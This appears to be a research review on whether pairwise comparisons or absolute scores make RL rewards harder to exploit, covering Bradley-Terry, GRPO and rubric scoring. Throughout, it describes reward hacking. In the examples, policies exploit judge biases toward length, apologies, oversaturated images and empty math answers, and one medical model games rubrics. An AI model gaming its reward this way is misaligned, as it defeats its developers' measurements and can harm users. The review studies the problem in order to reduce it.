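# Pairwise comparisons and absolute scores as rewards in reinforcement learning: which is harder to exploit?

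## What are absolute and pairwise rewards, and what does it mean to exploit one?

Reinforcement learning gives a model's outputs a number, called a reward, and changes the model so that it produces high-reward outputs more often. In a computer game, the reward can be the game's own score. Text and images have no such score, so developers use a judge, usually a second model, to evaluate the outputs. The judge can give each output a number on its own, which is called an absolute score, or pointwise scoring in many papers. It can also look at two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison.

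Judges make errors, and a model trained on their rewards tends to learn to exploit those errors. Its reward then keeps rising while its outputs stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Several groups have argued that a judge that compares outputs is harder to exploit than one that scores them individually, but experiments so far have had mixed results. Part of the confusion is that "comparison" can refer to three different stages of training.

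### The training loop

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date the next day, when he and the girl will cycle to the beach. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling, the nerves and the request for tips. Summary B leaves out the cycling and the nerves but mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. A reader can score the summaries, for example by giving A six points out of seven and B five, or compare them by just picking the better one, A. Stiennon's group collected comparisons for training and ratings on a seven-point scale to examine the finished models more closely.

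Reinforcement learning on such a model runs in a loop:

1. The training program draws a prompt, here a Reddit post, from a large collection.
2. The policy, which is the model under training, writes one or more outputs. It picks each word at random from its own probabilities, so the same post can yield many different summaries.
3. The judge evaluates the outputs. It may be a reward model, a network that developers have trained for this purpose, or a general language model with a prompt that asks for an evaluation.
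4. A rule turns the evaluation into a reward, one number per output. An absolute score can serve as the reward directly. A comparison needs some further construction.
5. The learning algorithm works out each output's advantage, meaning how much better than expected it did. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable, and outputs with a negative advantage become less so.

The loop repeats thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with 512 outputs in each, or about 5.3 million outputs. People cannot judge at that rate, so the judge is nearly always a machine. In that run it was a set of fixed rules that checked mathematical answers and tested code, but no such rules exist for judging whether a summary is good.

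Most versions of the loop also include a KL penalty, a charge on the policy for moving away from the model it started as. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Stiennon and colleagues subtracted it from the judge's score:

reward = score − β · log( probability of the output under the policy now / its probability under the starting model )

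The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become a thousand times likelier to write a certain summary than the starting model was. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the summary loses 0.69 points. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Its strength varies a good deal between training runs. In the *DeepSeek-R1* run, β was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the policy rather than from the original.

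### The Bradley-Terry model and its free constant

The loop needs numbers, and a comparison is only a verdict. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid( r(A) − r(B) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

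Suppose summary A has a score of 2 and summary B has a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73% of comparisons. With equal scores, each summary should win 50%, and a 2-point lead raises the higher-scoring summary's share to about 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

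To fit a reward model, developers start with human verdicts and look for the scores that make those verdicts most probable. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual verdict. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the human picked A and 1.31 when the human picked B. A verdict for B therefore pulls the two scores together, and enough such verdicts reverse their order. Christiano and colleagues also corrected for careless raters by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a win never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in scores.

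Now add 100 to both scores. A has 102, B has 101, the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.73. The same holds for any constant and any number of outputs, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, and each prompt may have a constant of its own. Comparisons between summaries of the same post thus fix the differences between their scores and leave the overall level open. If a summary of one post has a score of 102 and a summary of another post has a score of 3, the comparisons give no reason to think the first a better piece of work. Nobody ever compared the two. (The scale is not free in the same way. Doubling both scores doubles the difference, and the prediction moves from 0.73 to 0.88.)

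Does the missing constant do any harm? For the policy's choice among answers to one prompt, it does none. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the argument. When the objective is the average score minus a KL penalty, the best possible policy has a known form:

best probability of an output ∝ its starting probability · e^(score / β)

Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies every output's weight by the same factor, e^(c/β), which disappears once the weights are rescaled to sum to one. So two reward models that differ only by a constant per prompt predict the same verdicts and lead to the same ideal policy. The constants matter when someone uses the scores across prompts, for example to discard every answer below a fixed threshold. In practice, developers set the level by convention. Stiennon et al. shifted the scores so that the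 human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Christiano et al. normalised theirs to a mean of zero because the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined".

### Three places where a comparison can enter

A training pipeline can use comparisons when people or models produce the labels, when developers train the reward model on those labels, and when the policy receives its reward. The choice at each stage is largely independent of the others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division into preference collection, reward modelling and usage.

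Labels are the most familiar case. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips from simulated robot tasks and Atari games. People could pick one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them. The team asked for comparisons mainly because it found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

The choice of loss for a reward model is separate from the choice of input, so a pairwise loss can train a network that scores one output at a time. In the Bradley-Terry recipe, the network scores output A and output B separately, and only the loss compares them. A different design takes both outputs as input at once and predicts which is better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives to a pairwise loss, including regression, which trains the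 network to reproduce a human rating, and classification, which trains it to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

The type of labels also doesn't determine the loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that several methods build pairwise targets even though numerical values are available for each item. When the judge is a general language model, developers may skip this stage and just prompt it for a number or a winner.

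The signal the policy receives matters most for reward hacking, because this is what the policy learns to exploit. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, that signal is an absolute score, even though the reward model is trained on comparisons. Christiano's group in 2017 and Stiennon's group in 2020 both collected comparisons and trained the reward model with a pairwise loss, but they then rewarded the policy with the model's score for each output on its own. When a policy trained this way learns to exploit the reward model, it is therefore exploiting an absolute score.

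Industry still works this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, and the team uses those rankings to train two reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. One scores each response separately. The other reads both responses together, in random order, and picks the better one. Only the first model's scores guide the reinforcement learning. The team then uses both models to estimate the new version's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the old version. Nie's group expects including the pairwise model to help against reward hacking, which makes little sense unless the two models make different mistakes.

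A single system can combine pairwise and pointwise training. For *DeepSeek-R1*, which was built on the run above, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs with a pairwise loss. A language model labelled the pairs, judging each one four times with the order of the responses shuffled, because such judges often favour an answer because of its position. For safety, DeepSeek labelled responses one at a time as safe or unsafe and trained the safety model pointwise.

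Direct preference optimization, a well-known method introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. It uses the formula for the best policy to rewrite the Bradley-Terry loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities. For every pair, training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. The method needs no judge or separate reward model, and it doesn't generate new outputs during training.

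### Group normalisation

Most recent experiments use an algorithm that muddies the distinction a little further. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice, including Stiennon's, relied on an algorithm called PPO with an extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the extra network. The policy writes a whole group of outputs for one prompt, the judge scores each, and the group itself supplies the expectation:

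advantage of output i = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. For a smaller example, four summaries of one post might score 6, 6, 4 and 4. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the formula gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every word in a summary gets that summary's advantage.

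Adding 100 to all four scores leaves the advantages unchanged. GRPO removes the same constant that the Bradley-Terry model leaves undetermined, so it works well with a reward model whose scores have an arbitrary level for each prompt. It also removes the scale, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 5.1, 5.1, 4.9 and 4.9 also give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a difference of 0.2 points, which may be only noise in the judge, pushes the policy as hard as a difference of two points. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses this bias and a proposal to leave out the division. However, leaving it out gives less weight to questions that the policy almost always gets wrong, and the rare right answer to such a question can be valuable for training.

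GRPO uses absolute rewards in the sense meant here, even though each advantage depends on the other outputs in the group. The judge scores each summary alone, so its errors are already in the scores before the mean is subtracted. Suppose the two summaries that scored six owe their lead to a phrase that the judge overrates by two points. Both get a positive advantage, and the phrase spreads. Once all four summaries contain it, the bonus is also in the mean and cancels out. Training then stops rewarding the phrase but does not remove it.

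### What counts as exploiting a judge

Theorists distinguish the proxy reward, which the judge gives, from the true reward, which measures what the developers want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and found that hardly any proxy qualifies. If the policy may assign any probabilities to actions, two genuinely different rewards can meet this condition only when one of them is constant. Any imperfect judge that prefers some outputs to others can therefore, in principle, lead a policy to lower true reward. Whether and how soon this happens in training is an empirical question.

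A concrete error shows why this happens. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an improvement made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested preferred it only 62.6% of the time. The model overvalued length. Before training, a flaw like this does little harm, because few summaries are padded. During training, the policy's outputs drift towards whatever scores well, and can become kinds of text that the reward model's training data barely covered. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relates this to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

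To detect exploitation, researchers periodically evaluate the policy with a gold judge, a stronger or verified evaluator whose verdicts are never used in the reward. They look for a training reward that rises while the gold judge's score falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this pattern as its working signal but warns that it can miss exploits that are present from the first step or that raise the reward without changing quality.

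Stiennon's group used people as the gold judges. They trained policies to varying degrees against one early reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation helped, but with heavier optimisation human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. Because human labels are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of humans, and could therefore trace the whole curve. In mathematics the gold judge can be the answer key, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a policy trained with a weaker language model as its judge quickly learned to exploit that judge.

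For open-ended writing, the usual gold judge is now one or more stronger language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three frontier models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each response twice every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger model from another family. It acknowledges that the stronger model is not ground truth, but argues that a fixed bias only shifts a judge's curve up or down and cannot make one curve fall while the other rises. This argument does not cover a bias that depends on what the policy is changing. If a gold judge unfairly marked down long answers, its scores would decline as answers grew longer, even if readers did not mind the length.

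In other cases, the evidence of exploitation comes from whatever outside measure was available. DeepSeek reports that training against its helpfulness reward model raised the reward while results on CodeForces, a programming competition site, fell. The developers call this reward hacking, and they limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. But a helpfulness model doesn't measure contest programming, so some of the drop may be forgetting. Meta's case is closer to the definition, because the outside measure was what the company wanted. The twelfth version of its chat model won 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user traffic, according to the reward model, where successful versions had won 50 to 65%. On internal prompts it won only 43.7%. When Meta tested it on real users, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%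 as a warning.

The gap between the training reward and the gold score is a poor way to compare a score-based judge with a comparison-based one because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, the gap changes with the units and zero point of the reward. A judge that gives one to ten points and a judge that yields a win rate share neither. If the comparisons are between outputs of the same policy, the average training reward stays at one half, since every win for one output is a loss for another. A sounder test is to evaluate the policies trained against each judge with the same gold judge and see which one's quality holds up longer.

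## How do policies exploit absolute scores?

Researchers link reward hacking to three weaknesses of absolute scores. First, a judge overrates some outputs, and training leads the policy to produce more of them. Second, the same score can mean different things for different prompts. Third, when a policy's outputs are similar, their scores are close, so small errors determine which output training favours. The evidence is much stronger for the first weakness than for the other two.

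### Errors at the top of the scale

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far a policy can raise a flawed score before quality falls. They replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and judged the results with the gold model. They tried both reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

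Under both, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two simple formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, α sets the early gain, and β sets the later damage. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. At about 2.7 times that value of d, the policy is no better than when it started. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

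Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could go further before quality fell. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, so policy size mattered less than one might expect. In these runs, a KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier along the curve, without raising it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

For quality to fall instead of levelling off, the errors in the scores have to get worse as the policy changes. Random error would not be enough. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise that varies as much as the quality does. An output that scores one point higher is then, on average, half a point better, so more optimisation still helps. Gao's team thinks the errors get worse because the outputs stop resembling the reward model's training data. If longer answers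 were always better in that data, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Individual cases fit this account. The reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gave high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy kept producing such responses until training collapsed. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model scored a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem above 99.8% of all responses, even though the answer was wrong and was not in the required format.

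Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chasing the Tail* why errors near the top do the most harm. Under a KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a weight that grows as e^(score/β), where β is now the strength of the penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an output scored 1.0 gets about 148 times the weight of an equally likely output scored 0.5, so an error in the middle of the range hardly affects what the policy learns. They also calculated the effect of a judge that ranks the best outputs in reverse order and everything else correctly. The policy looks fine under light optimisation, but its win rate collapses under heavier optimisation. When the judge ranks the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate quickly approaches the best possible.

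The calculation assumes that a score depends only on an output's true quality, so two equally good outputs score the same. With real judges, an apology can raise the score of one and not the other. The team's training results are still consistent with the calculation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using lists of grading criteria that GPT-4.1 had written. With the initial criteria, the model won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger version of itself. This rose to 22.4% with criteria refined to separate two good answers, and to 26.5% with criteria refined to separate two excellent ones. With four varied pairs of excellent answers, it reached 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so they show improvement only by its own standard.

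*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The study used win rate judged by GPT-4 as its gold measure. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the rise and fall of the gold measure seem more dependable than the exact formula.

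The other revision concerns data. Gao's group found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean rule. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest gold score a policy can reach grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The study varied M from 600 to 300,000 and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. If the gain is simply proportional to √(log M), the peak rises by about 40% over that range. The fit is close, although log M without the square root fits almost as well for the smallest reward models. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing outputs instead of training a policy, so they did not test the rule in reinforcement learning.

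The reward models in Gao's and Aouad's experiments all learned from comparisons, which did not prevent the damage.

### Calibration across prompts

A summary of a simple post and a summary of a confusing one may both score 7 but differ a lot in quality. This is expected with reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Gao's team had to shift every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero before they could compare the models.

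It is less clear that a policy can exploit a judge that scores some prompts more generously than others, because the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Suppose the judge gives the answers to one prompt 7 and 8, and the answers to another 3 and 4. A training program that subtracts the average of the whole batch, 5.5, will raise the probability of both answers to the first prompt and lower the probability of both answers to the second. But the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one, so a bonus that every answer gets has no effect on average, though it makes training noisier. GRPO removes this noise by subtracting each prompt's own average.

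Differences in the spread of scores matter more. If the judge's scores range from 2 to 9 on one prompt and from 6.5 to 7.5 on another, the first prompt dominates training even when its answers vary no more in quality. GRPO corrects this too, by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores. That division is also the most likely cause of the third mechanism.

### Compressed scores

As a policy improves, its outputs for a given prompt become more alike, and a judge that scores them one at a time may give them nearly equal scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who train image generators, argue in *Pref-GRPO* that group normalisation of these scores leads to reward hacking. They call the effect an "illusory advantage".

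Their derivation starts from GRPO's advantage. Write Δrᵢ for the difference between an output's score and the group mean, and σ for the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = Δrᵢ / σ

Leave out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits each update. GRPO then maximises the average over the group of ρᵢ · Aᵢ, where ρᵢ is the output's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the policy generated it. (For an image generator there is also an average over the steps that turn noise into a picture.) The gradient, which gives the direction and size of the update, is the average of Aᵢ times the gradient of ρᵢ. Since σ is the same number for the whole group, it moves to the front:

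gradient = (1/σ) · average of ( Δrᵢ · gradient of ρᵢ )

Wang's team concludes that the size of the gradient is proportional to 1/σ, so that normalisation blows up the differences in tightly clustered groups.

If four images score 0.86, 0.87, 0.87 and 0.88, the mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the formula multiplies each score's difference from the mean by about 141. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 produce the same advantages, because their standard deviation is about 0.21 and the multiplier is about 4.7. The top image therefore gets the same advantage whether it beats the mean by 0.01 or by 0.3.

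The example also shows that the phrase "proportional to 1/σ" holds only if the differences Δrᵢ stay fixed while σ shrinks. In practice, the differences and σ shrink together. The average squared advantage in a group is always one, so a tightly clustered group doesn't produce systematically larger updates than other groups. It gets the same weight as they do, even though its evidence would justify less.

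A small gap between absolute scores may be noise from the judge. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this for agents that handle open-ended tasks such as planning trips. They say that scores from improving policies bunch in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When they had a language model score the same outputs repeatedly, the scores varied about as much between repeats as between outputs in a group. Equally good outputs would show about as much spread, because a single round of scoring already contains the judge's noise. The measurement covers only one query, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

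But noise of this kind is a different problem from reward hacking, because a policy can only exploit errors that consistently favor the same behavior. If the judge's errors are random, a different accident decides the winner in each group. The resulting updates largely cancel and the policy stops improving, which is the main symptom that *ArenaRL* describes.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang's team trained the same image generator against two reward models, and it exploited such errors in both. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the pictures became heavily oversaturated, and quality began to collapse at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its run failed sooner, as the theory predicts. But this comparison covers only two reward models, which surely differ in other ways.

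The outside measures gave conflicting results for the HPSv2 run. The generator's score on the team's prompt-following benchmark fell from 61.3 to 58.8, but three quality models not used in training rated its pictures slightly above the untrained generator's. All three give absolute scores, and they may well share some of HPSv2's preferences.

### Is the division to blame?

Some algorithms don't divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", drops both this division and GRPO's division by the length of each response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced it, argues that the first division gives extra weight to questions on which a group's rewards barely vary, meaning those that are very easy or very hard for the policy, and that the second penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones. In a test on competition mathematics, Dr. GRPO's reward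 rose much as GRPO's did, and its wrong answers were considerably shorter.

If the illusory advantage causes reward hacking, Dr. GRPO should reduce it. The mathematics experiments can't show this, because a rule checked the answers and there was no judge to exploit. They also involve very little amplification. When every reward is 0 or 1 and a group has eight answers, the smallest standard deviation above zero is about 0.33 and the largest is 0.5. The multiplier 1/σ therefore stays between 2 and about 3, compared with 141 in the image example. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that the multiplier averaged 2.84 for the hardest prompts and 2.43 for easy ones over five training runs, a difference of 17%.

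Other results favour leaving out the division, but they don't concern reward hacking either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), leaving it out raised a measure of how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty by 0.06 on average. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that the division generally hurt final performance on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Another option is to discard uninformative groups. DAPO, another relative of GRPO, drops groups whose standard deviation is zero (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*), but this rule would still keep a group with a standard deviation of 0.007.

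Wang's team anticipated part of the objection, arguing that shrinking or clipping the advantages only makes each update smaller. They say training still rewards the policy for any increase in the score, including increases caused by the judge's bias. They did not test this by training a version without the division, but they report less hacking when they replaced the scores with win rates.

The reply is probably right, because Gao's 2022 policies overoptimised under PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. Dropping the division may not even slow overoptimisation much. Many training programs use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. When nearly all groups have tightly clustered scores, removing the division shrinks nearly all the gradients, and Adam largely compensates, though a KL penalty would gain some relative weight. Removing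 the division mainly helps when only some groups have well-separated scores, because those groups then count for more.

But if the reply is right, the root cause is a consistent bias in the scores, not normalisation as *Pref-GRPO* argues, and normalisation lets that bias steer the policy even when the gaps between scores are tiny. Training against HPSv2 with and without the division would show how much the division contributes.

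### Rubric scores

A rubric splits an absolute score into weighted criteria. The judge checks which ones an answer meets, and the reward is usually the sum of their weights. This should make the judge rely less on vague impressions, but it also lets a policy make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an example from medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medical questions that came with rubrics. On a health benchmark, the model's coverage score, based on detailed rubrics like those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score, based on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which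 required that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced both scores, so the gap comes from what it checked. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In creative writing, however, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

The team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again to see what the reward depended on. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase.

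Length is the obvious suspect, since the trained model's answers were four times as long as before. The team halved the response limit, which made answers 42% shorter, and appropriateness was still only 27.1. New weights for the criteria left it at 25.3. A KL penalty brought it back only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much at all. What helped was a different way of adding up the same criteria:

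| How the reward combined the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups that count only if every criterion in them holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

All three rewards are absolute scores, so much of the damage came from how this score was built. Even the best of them recovered less than 40% of the loss. The team's method, which also rewrites the criteria and adds conditions that void a group, reached 36.8. On science questions, regrouping the original criteria recovered very little.

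### Which errors a policy finds

A judge can have many flaws, and a given policy exploits only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which. Their policy solved mathematics problems, and a language model accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with the reference solution, so the absolute score had only two values. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no mathematics. The team studied 14 patterns of such responses and used a rule-based answer checker as the gold judge.

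Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The team therefore defined a pattern's exposure as the share of responses that contain it multiplied by the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per training step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time receives about six undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of responses receives about 0.7.

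The starting policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses. The team therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on data that contained each pattern at one of three doses. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that fooled the judge most often came first in only 6 of those runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often came first in only 2. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, exposure again correctly predicted which would come first every time. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation, so the result is useful for predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first, but much less so for estimating how often exploitation arises without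 planting.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. One judge graded 97.9% of these answers correctly, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from graded 93.3% correctly, and policies exploited it in one of three runs. The more accurate judge was much easier to fool with empty responses, which ordinary accuracy tests rarely include.

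Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, those that the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 21% of all responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one. Most of that difference comes from subtracting the group mean, which puts an accepted response 0.79 above the mean on hard problems and 0.36 above it on easy ones, a ratio of 2.2. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a factor of only about 1.2, so Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, would leave most of the effect in place.

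In six runs, a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Lyu and colleagues explain that once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group mean rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, so it no longer has an advantage. Only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can still gain, and only if the policy still produces it.

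## How is a comparison turned into a reward?

A comparison identifies the better of two outputs, but the learning algorithm needs a number for each one. Developers can produce that number in several ways, which differ in how many judge calls they need and how much information they keep.

### Win rates within a group

The most direct method compares every output in a group with every other output. Each output's reward is then its win rate:

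wᵢ = (number of outputs that i beats) / (G − 1)

Here G is the size of the group. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues replace the scores in GRPO's advantage formula with these win rates. Suppose the judge ranks four summaries A, B, C and D, from best to worst. A wins all three of its comparisons, B wins two, C wins one and D wins none, so their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

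Any consistent ranking of four outputs gives exactly these advantages, whether A is far or barely better than D. This limits the effect of a single extreme score. With absolute scores, an output that scores above seven equal ones gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, while the top output in a consistent ranking of eight gets only 1.53.

But win rates also don't show how close each comparison was. Four nearly identical images still get advantages from −1.34 to 1.34 if the judge picks a winner in every pair and its verdicts are consistent. Wang's team argues that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a wider spread makes no difference by itself. Which outputs win and how evenly the rewards are spaced can make a difference.

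The verdicts may also fail to form a ranking. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, then A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3, and training treats them as equally good.

The main drawback is the cost. A group of G outputs needs G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. Wang's team timed this for an image generator, with four groups per training step and the judge running on four separate GPUs:

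| Outputs per group | Judge calls per step, scores | Judge calls per step, win rates | Time, scores | Time, win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 112 | 3 s | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 480 | 5 s | 22 s |

Time grew more slowly than the number of calls because the judge handled many requests in parallel. The 112 calls come to 28 per group, so the judge saw each pair only once, in one order.

Comparing outputs in pairs can take too much compute when the judge reads long texts or reasons at length. *IRPM* (2026) gives this as the reason for training a judge on pairs but having it score outputs one at a time. The judge in *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead reads a whole group at once and returns scores and a ranking in a single call, though that call has a much longer input.

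### Comparison with a fixed anchor

Comparing each output with the same anchor needs only one comparison per output. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, used this method at ByteDance to train language models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt they prepared an anchor answer before training. Their judge is a language model that reads two answers and says "yes" or "no" to the question of whether one is better than the other. The reward comes from the probabilities of those words, averaged over both presentation orders:

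reward of y = ½ · [ P(judge prefers y, when y comes first) + P(judge prefers y, when the anchor comes first) ]

Suppose the judge gives y a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and a 50% chance when it comes second. The reward is the average, 0.6. If the judge adds ten percentage points for whichever answer comes first, averaging removes that bias exactly. An answer identical to its anchor always gets 0.5. But averaging does not remove a bias such as a preference for long answers, because the longer answer benefits in both orders.

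Averaging also doubles the number of judge calls, from eight to sixteen for eight outputs. To reduce position bias in the judge itself, Xu's team also trained it on every pair in both orders and added a small penalty whenever the two verdicts disagreed.

The method depends on the choice of anchor. Xu's team sampled n answers from the starting model and kept the one that a pointwise reward model scored highest, so absolute scores still had a role. The team then trained a smaller model against different anchors and measured its average result on an internal set of tests:

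| Anchor | Average result |
|---|---|
| A single sampled answer | 39.2 |
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the decline after 30 to the pointwise model, whose top scores become less trustworthy as it chooses from more answers. The best-of-n overoptimisation described above now affects the anchor. Surprisingly, the worst of five answers made a better anchor than a single sampled answer. The team explains that a single answer may be good for one prompt and poor for the next, so the same reward means different things. Neighbouring settings differ by only a few tenths of a point, so the best value of n is uncertain.

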